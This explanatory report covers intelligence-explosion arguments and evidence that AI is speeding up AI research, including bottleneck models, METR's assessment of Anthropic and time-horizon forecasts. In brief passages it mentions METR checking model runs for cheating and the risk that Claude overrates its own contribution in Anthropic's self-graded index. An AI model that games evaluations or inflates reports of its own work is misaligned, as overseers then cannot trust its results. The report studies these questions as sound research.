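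In AI research, the slow component is probably experiments. Researchers have to test a new training method to know whether it works, and testing takes chips and time. If half the time in a typical project were spent waiting for experiments, even unlimited AI researchers could at most double its speed.

A fixed bottleneck also limits a feedback loop more than it limits a single project. If s, the share of work that better software can't speed up, stays fixed, effective research effort can't rise past a certain level, however good the software gets. Meanwhile, ideas keep getting harder to find, so growth must eventually slow. An explosion can continue only if s keeps shrinking.

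More AI labor might well reduce the amount of computing power that AI research needs. A company with plenty of AI labor and too few chips could run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully and catch bugs before starting them. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and trucks, so extra labor achieves nothing without extra chips. Above 1, labor can make up for missing chips without limit. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) contains a first attempt to estimate this number for leading AI companies, but the result depends on the economic model. In the baseline version, computing power and labor are strong substitutes. In a version that accounts for the growing size of experiments at the scale of the leading AI models, the elasticity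 is near zero.

The disagreement is about whether important discoveries from small experiments carry over to large models. If a trick that works on a small model usually works on a large one, AI researchers can find many such tricks with the chips they have, but if they have to test everything near full size, the supply of chips will limit them almost immediately. The question remains open because the data behind both estimates are thin, particularly on how much computing power companies use for research.

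Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1, which means that more labor always helps but helps less and less. They imagine AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labor, but by their equation it makes software progress only about 15 times faster. They also draw on a survey in which five AI researchers estimated that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. Davidson and Houlden settle on a median estimate of 8 times faster for software progress, with a range from 2 to 32. None of the people surveyed has worked with that much AI labor, so their answers are educated guesses.

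Human researchers could be a bottleneck too. In the standard equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Karthik Tadepalli of the AI governance research organization GovAI finds this implausible, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli therefore treats research as a large set of different tasks and distinguishes efficiency, which is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform, from capability, which is the share of tasks it can perform at all.

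An intelligence explosion requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, research is limited by how fast people do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same chips have to be spread over more and more tasks, and the total amount of AI labor doesn't grow. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can happen even if AI never does every task, as long as the share done by humans shrinks quickly.

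Tadepalli's formula for the human bottleneck includes the simple limit of 1/s as a special case. If only people can do a share s of the tasks, and tasks can't substitute for each other at all, research can grow to at most 1/s times its original level. A human share of 10 per cent would then limit growth to tenfold, but with the moderate substitution that Tadepalli uses in his calculations, the limit would be about 370-fold. So critics who cite only the size of the human share haven't shown how much it limits research.

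### Are ideas getting harder to find too quickly?

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI could approach human intelligence, but he disputes the claim that explosive growth in intelligence would follow. Besides pointing to bottlenecks, he argues that good ideas run out, that growth runs into physical limits, that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it, and that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.

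Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. His best evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. According to Thorstad, the paper found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because the industry devoted far more money and staff to it. Thorstad adds that using AI to do the research wouldn't help, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

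This shows that β is greater than zero, which hardly anyone in the debate denies, and Davidson and Houlden build it into their model. Whether an explosion follows depends on how β compares with λ, and the semiconductor figures are surprisingly favorable to one. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled between 21 and 22 times over those 43 years, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Transistor counts therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, and in the growth model that ratio is λ/β. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the effort going into chip research, chip progress would have accelerated sharply. It didn't, because research effort grew through spending and hiring, much more slowly than the chips improved.

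Thorstad's point about computing power is a better reply to this than his point about ideas. Doubling the number of transistors in a computer doesn't make it twice as good a researcher. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study by Thompson and colleagues in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling.

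The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they look. Elo points measure players' strength in those games, and a gain of 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers had already noticed that the choice of scale can decide whether intelligence seems to explode, since any measure that shows explosive growth can be rescaled into one that doesn't. The useful scale for the feedback loop is research output. On that scale, software that runs twice as many copies of the same AI on the same chips directly doubles the labor, but it is much less clear how many extra copies a smarter AI is worth.

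Physical limits matter most to forecasts that rely on better hardware. Thorstad notes that transistors were already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Building a factory takes years, however fast AI can design the chips. These limits would hold back an explosion that needed ever more chips, but they are a weaker objection to the idea that AI could get much better using the chips companies already own.

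How much evidence a forecaster needs depends on how large an explosion they predict. Thorstad, who demands extraordinary evidence, has in mind AI that becomes many times more intelligent than people, as in a model by Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and approaches infinity at eighteen months. He notes that in 1960, when world population growth was accelerating, a well-known model projected that the population would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed. Measurements of rapid progress today can't show that it will last through a millionfold gain, so a forecaster whose prediction depends on such a gain should have a separate argument for it. Predicting a few years of unusually fast progress would require much less evidence.

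### An explosion in software alone

Forethought, a research organization, has done much of the work on what would happen if AI did all AI research while the number of chips stayed the same. Eth and Davidson argued that progress might accelerate under those conditions, and Davidson and Houlden later built on their paper.

They combine λ and β into a single number, r, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It equals λ/β, reduced somewhat because the supply of computing power for experiments doesn't grow along with the labor. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. To estimate r, they start with a measurement of image-recognition software by the research group Epoch AI and make several adjustments.

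| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Starting point: each doubling of researchers doubled training efficiency 1.4 times | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Researchers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer pick up easy gains by moving to larger hardware | 1.7 |
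| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Only the first figure is a measurement of r, and it comes from one area of AI. The adjustments are reasonable, but the result is very sensitive to them. The largest one doubles r to account for greater capability. Davidson and Houlden chose a factor of 2 because small machine-learning experiments suggested about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. They trust the experiments more. Using 1.7 alone would lower the final estimate to about 1.0, the threshold between progress speeding up and slowing down. Without any adjustment for capability, the estimate would be 0.6.

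To reflect this uncertainty, they use a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60 per cent chance that progress would at least begin by accelerating. They also assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the best that is physically possible. They estimate how far away that limit is by comparing AI with people. A human lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10^24 computing operations, and they suppose that training the first AI to automate research fully might take 10^28. Software could then become 10,000 times more efficient before it matched the brain. The brain probably isn't the limit either, since nobody lives long enough to take in all the data that a brain could use. Their range for the remaining improvement is between 6 and 16 factors of ten, which they say involves a fair amount of guesswork.

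Davidson and Houlden ran simulations with values drawn from these ranges. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years of progress in one year. They think thirty years of progress in one year would require a major change in how AI works.

Most of that speed comes from the initial jump when AI takes over the research, and comparatively little from the feedback afterwards. They assume that software has lately been doubling every three months and accounts for half of all AI progress. A constant sixfold speed-up in software progress would therefore produce three years of overall progress in one year, without any further acceleration. Under their assumptions, the initial speed-up has about a 60 per cent chance of being at least sixfold. At their median values, each doubling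 takes about 97 per cent as long as the last, and the acceleration ends a sixth of the way to the limit, when r drops below 1. The feedback matters more for the extreme outcomes, which require progress to keep accelerating for a long time.

Even three years of AI progress in one year would be a very large change. Davidson and Houlden point out that three years separated GPT-2, an early language model little known outside the field, from the first version of ChatGPT. Their simulations start with AI that can already do everything an AI researcher does.

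Others expect the process to stall sooner. Davidson and Houlden cite Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a single tenfold improvement in algorithms. Their skepticism would be hard to answer if experiments need chips in fixed proportion to labor, because the Forethought model assumes an elasticity of 1, which rules out such a bottleneck.

Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both of which must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. He bases the capability figure on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that AI can complete, and the efficiency figure on published estimates of how quickly the computing power that algorithms need is falling. The uncertainty is again wide, with efficiency returns plausibly anywhere from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew the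 uncertain quantities at random from their plausible ranges, an explosion followed in 49 per cent of cases.

The 49 per cent figure depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. None of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth did. Tadepalli also leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments or training. Including that as a further hurdle could only lower the figure.

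His 1.07 and Forethought's 1.2 aren't fully independent estimates, since both depend on research into algorithmic efficiency by some of the same people. They also don't measure quite the same thing, so their closeness is weaker confirmation than it would otherwise be. Both best guesses are close to 1, and both error ranges extend well above and below it. On present evidence, a software-only explosion is a serious possibility, but nobody can say with much confidence whether it is probable.

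### Possible is not the same as near

None of these estimates gives a date for an intelligence explosion. Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins when a company puts fully automated AI research into use, and it would run the same way whether that happened in 2027 or 2060. They also assume that nobody pauses to check the new systems for safety or legal risk. Tadepalli's condition describes what happens eventually, as software keeps improving, so his 49 per cent isn't the probability of an explosion by any particular year.

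A forecast of an early explosion therefore needs evidence that AI will soon be able to do most AI research, as well as an argument that λ exceeds β. AI might automate the research soon but then meet steep diminishing returns, which would give a one-time jump in speed followed by a slowdown. Or the returns might be excellent, but a few research tasks might still require people for decades.

Cunningham and colleagues have estimated how strong the loop is now. They measure AI ability with an index published by Epoch AI and calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Using reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they roughly estimate that the actual effect has been about 9 per cent since the arrival of coding agents, AI systems that write and test software on their own. That is below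 the threshold, but the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out that it will reach 15 per cent in the near future. Even then, an explosion wouldn't be guaranteed, because a shortage of chips, data or human judgment could bring the effect back below 15 per cent and end the growth spurt.

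## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is already speeding up AI research at Anthropic, though by far less than the company's most striking figures suggest. An outside group that examined the company's internal data in autumn 2026 thinks Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI. OpenAI describes similar changes in its researchers' work but gives no comparable figure for the overall pace. No measurement so far shows that the acceleration sustains itself, as an intelligence explosion would require.

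### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before the company released a preview of its coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic counts only lines that reach production and that it can trace to Claude. This probably understates Claude's share, because the tracing has gaps and automatic tools produce some of the remaining lines. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

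In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines ignores the quality of the code.

Much of AI research isn't coding, so in September Anthropic published an index that covers the rest. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where no human is involved. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Nearly all of that rise came after March, when the share was still 1 per cent, as The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads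 a quarter of work* reports. By August, more than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least level 3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, but none had reached level 5.

According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorting them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then researched how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Claude could easily overrate its own contribution, so a check by human raters would make the 26 per cent figure more convincing. The index also measures only who does the work, so it would be the same even if Claude took as long over a task as a person.

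OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning AI that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) bases this claim on the company's own measurements and sets March 2028 as the target for a full automated AI researcher. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor. That figure counts all the time the agents ran, whether or not they achieved anything.

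OpenAI's success figures are more informative. Of the four-to-eight-hour tasks (measured by how long a person would take) that agents completed successfully over the previous six months, more than half needed at least one human intervention. This is consistent with the claim about the intern, because the definition allows for human direction, but it means researchers can't yet hand over a day's work and expect to find it finished. High-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

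### How good AI is at research

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal and a computer can score the result. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The 52-fold figure depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up in real training. But the comparison between models is fair, and it shows very rapid progress at this kind of task.

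Anthropic has also tried a more open-ended problem, finding out how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, where it would matter most.

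Choosing what to try next seems to be harder for AI. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a bad next step, showed Claude the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whether Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model's suggestion won 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time.

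Some outside evidence is less favorable. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers the agents produced. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, though the original authors knew their questions well and had no obvious reason to judge the agents generously. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing no improvement. According to OpenAI's own logs, agents' success rate rose between January and July. Naam's reading and the logs could both be right, because researchers choose which tasks to give an agent and probably avoid the ones they expect it to fail.

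### From more code to more research

AI can write most of a laboratory's code without speeding up its research very much. Take a project that needs 100 hours: 40 to write code, 35 to choose experiments and interpret the results, and 25 to wait for the experiments to run. Now suppose AI writes 80 per cent of the code almost instantly. People spend 8 hours writing the rest and 6 hours checking what the AI wrote, so coding takes 14 hours instead of 40 and goes about 2.9 times faster. The other 60 hours stay the same. In the bottleneck formula, s is 0.6 and k is 2.9:

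1 / (0.6 + 0.4/2.9) ≈ 1.35

The project now takes 74 hours, so research goes 1.35 times as fast. If AI wrote all the code instantly and nobody needed to check it, the project would still take 60 hours, and research would go 1.67 times as fast.

Anthropic says that human review became a new bottleneck as its staff began producing more code. OpenAI similarly expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it names computing power as another limit.

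However, the example doesn't easily explain Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. If every project needs a fixed amount of code, a laboratory that finishes 1.35 times as many projects should write only 1.35 times as much. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses the eightfold figure to argue that the gain must be larger. Kwa (2026) assumes that a line of code is still worth as much as before 2025 and concludes that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. All of his economic models give this result, but some of his colleagues disagree with it.

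The assumption about the value of a line is the weak point. One reader who replied to Kwa described testing many more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error, and that the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic lists this among work that wouldn't have happened without Claude. If nobody had thought the fixes were worth four years of an engineer's time, the company gained less than four years of useful work.

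METR (2026) surveyed technical workers and found a similar gap between speed and value. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much the value of their work increased were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR thinks there are reasons to doubt even those numbers.

### Twice the pace

The strongest evidence that research as a whole has accelerated comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From mid-August to late October, METR's researchers interviewed Anthropic's staff and examined its training data, its use of computing power and its test scores, including those of unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a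 la IA* (2026). They thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). On this index, the company made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

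METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. With 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Applying the same share to METR's wider range gives roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted.

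Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepts that this makes the work harder to verify but says that publishing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's researchers also disagreed with each other about parts of the evidence.

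The index has its own weaknesses. It consists of easily checked tasks, on which AI improves fastest, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The estimate also depends on three models that Anthropic hasn't released. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace.

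Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR measured. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research employees was that they produced 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. In informal polls in October, users of the best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized a similar staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

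Even so, a company could move only twice as fast despite a twelvefold gain for individuals. If Davidson and Houlden's estimate for a very large increase in research labor also holds for smaller increases, 12 times as much labor would make software progress about 2.7 times as fast. They assume that software accounts for half of AI progress, so overall progress would be about 1.85 times as fast. This is very close to METR's figure but doesn't confirm it, because the twelvefold estimate is too unreliable.

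METR's finding surprised many people who follow the subject. In the spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. METR's range starts at 1.3, so Greenblatt may still prove nearly right.

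In its safety policy, Anthropic promises to take specific security measures by the time AI doubles the pace of its research progress. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks released in September, found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. By thezvi's account, the card also estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Both findings are consistent with the 1.7 calculated above. But Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold that its policy calls "dramatic acceleration". The range of 1.2 to 2.6 is compatible with either view. A separate METR paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from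 those models was low.

### What would show that the acceleration sustains itself

A research process can double in speed without speeding up any further. Coding agents might have given Anthropic a single jump in speed by removing one large source of delay, after which better models add little. In September, Cunningham and colleagues judged the feedback from each improvement to the next "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself. They estimated it at 9 per cent per index point, well short of the 15 needed. METR's later result doesn't overturn this, because METR measured how fast the models improve, not how much each improvement helps to produce the next.

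METR saw no evidence of major limits in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. However, it changed its mind several times during the assessment and says it isn't confident in that conclusion. It also found that people still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant, though it saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part.

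In another paper from September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others write that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame. AI could handle projects of that length without the loop becoming strong enough to sustain itself.

The most direct test would measure how much each new model adds to research output when staff and computing power stay the same. A company could randomly assign comparable research teams to its newest model or the previous one, give them equal computing budgets for several months, and have outsiders grade the results without knowing which team used which model. Dividing the gain in output by the gain on the capability index would give the number that Cunningham and colleagues could only estimate roughly. If that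 number stayed above 15 per cent per point through several generations of models, not just one, self-sustaining acceleration would have begun.

An easier but less certain check would be to measure the time between equal gains on a test that outsiders had fixed in advance. Anthropic's latest step took about 12 months and would have taken 24 at the old pace. If the next two steps of the same size also took 12 months each, the speedup would have been a one-time jump. If they took 8 months and then 5, with computing power and staff growing no faster than before, progress would still be accelerating. The dates on which models finish training can't replace this measurement. Anthropic's last three unreleased models finished in quick succession between July and October, but a company can train several models at once, and the dates don't show how much better each one was.

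## What dates do capability trends and independent forecasters give?

If the best-known trend in AI ability continues, by 2027 or early 2028 AI could complete a software task that takes a skilled person a month, and between late 2027 and 2030 it could complete one that takes a year. Independent forecasters' median dates for some form of human-level AI vary far more, from 2027 to 2116, partly because the forecasters are predicting different events and disagree about how fast AI will improve.

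### Measuring AI in human hours

METR's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, not by how long the AI works, which is usually several times less.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a clear goal that a computer can check. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. One very slow person raises this less than they would raise an ordinary average. Each model then tries every task several times, and METR's staff check the runs for cheating.

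According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's successes against the logarithm of task length. The curve can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

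The 50 per cent chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would help with only some of its failures.

| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
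| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's January 2026 table. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. If horizons double every four months, a 20 per cent cut sets the trend back by less than six weeks.

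The choice of tasks can matter more. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes using its original suite, and the larger suite it adopted in January raised that estimate by more than half.

The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that the clear trend suggests METR is measuring something real. He also points out that a computer can score every METR task, and that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best on such tasks. So the horizon probably overstates AI's ability on work that is harder to judge.

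### How fast the horizon is growing

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January update (2026) found a doubling time of 89 days using only models released since 2024, compared with 109 days on the old suite. In May, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the horizon, and in June Anthropic reported a doubling "roughly every four months."

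Over a year, the horizon grows about 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months, 8-fold if it doubles every four months, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. The 89-day estimate is based on the fewest models, so one or two unusual ones could change it considerably.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes how one forecaster tried to allow for this uncertainty at the start of 2026. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The forecaster guessed 24 and gave an 80 per cent chance that the figure would be below about 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, and Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 by the spring.

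The fast growth in AI time horizons may be an artifact of measuring task difficulty by human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Increasing a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

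This makes the progress just after GPT-4 look less impressive, but it doesn't explain the recent pace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the easy stretch in February 2025, and the horizon then rose from 1 hour to 12 hours in a year, doubling about every 3.3 months.

Another weakness is that METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although some tasks had few successful attempts and others had none. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. But at a four-month doubling time, an error that large would move a forecast by only about five months.

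ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the long tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR estimates, and the true doubling time would be different.

The data are most limited for long tasks. METR had reliable human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January suite, and it warns that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. With so few tasks longer than a model's horizon, METR has little evidence of where the model's success rate falls to one half, so the figure for Mythos Preview is only a lower bound.

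In November, METR released an updated test that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

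### From 16 hours to a working year

Going from 16 hours to a work-month of about 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings, and going from 16 hours to a work-year of 2,000 hours takes about 7. Counting from March 2026 gives the following dates.

| Doubling time | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 (10 months) | November 2027 (20 months) |
| 4 months | May 2027 (14 months) | July 2028 (28 months) |
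| 7 months | March 2028 (24 months) | April 2030 (49 months) |

Starting instead from Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour time horizon METR could still measure, gives almost the same dates at a four-month doubling time. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to the same two milestones and describes the result as an extrapolation rather than a forecast of when AI will replace products. Its error bands show how much the dates depend on which models are included, but they leave out uncertainty about METR's tasks.

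The dates in the table assume that the trend continues, that METR's tasks represent real work, and that a 50% success rate is good enough. The last assumption is hard to accept for a year-long project. A company could run several attempts in parallel and keep the best, but only if it could tell which had succeeded.

METR also counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour math problems still count as one-hour tasks. Few people spend a year on a single task in this sense, so AI with a one-year horizon might complete projects that most employees never attempt and still be unable to do those employees' jobs.

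METR times people who are new to each task, like freelancers. Experienced employees who know the project work much faster, so the same tasks would take less time inside a company than METR's figures suggest. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the gap at up to tenfold and argues that data from inside AI companies point to far shorter time horizons.

In November, OpenAI reported that its agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these figures gives a 50 per cent horizon (the task length at which agents succeed half the time) of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. This calculation is crude because it uses only two data points for each month.

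On these figures, the horizon for real research was much shorter than METR's but doubled almost as fast, about every five months. If it kept doubling at that rate, OpenAI's agents would reach a horizon of one work-month around May 2029 and one work-year around the end of 2030. Both dates are more than two years later than in the four-month row of the table. At a success rate of 80 per cent, Naam finds a wider gap and much slower growth, so the dates also depend on how much failure a company can tolerate.

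Horizons also vary by field. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), models had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for software and reasoning tasks, though the horizons were growing at similar rates. At a four-month doubling time, a hundredfold gap is a lag of a little over two years. A forecast for "AI" should therefore specify which kinds of work it covers.

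### A second index, and mathematics

The Epoch Capabilities Index allows comparisons between models that took different tests, though its units have no natural meaning. According to Epoch AI, the top score was 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142.3 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1), and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). The top score rose by 16.5 points in the first 21 months and by almost 25 in the next 21, so progress was about one and a half times as fast in the second period.

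By Naam's rule of thumb, about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the horizon METR measures. At the recent rate of some 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. This agrees with the later estimates of METR's trend but doesn't independently confirm them, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested.

The public index has risen fairly steadily since 2024, without the near-doubling of pace that METR found in Anthropic's version. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, which wouldn't raise the top public score. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

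AI's performance in mathematics has improved faster than either measure would suggest. FrontierMath is a set of original problems written by mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. Epoch published a corrected set of 43 in June 2026, after finding errors in many FrontierMath problems. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer be used to compare the strongest models.

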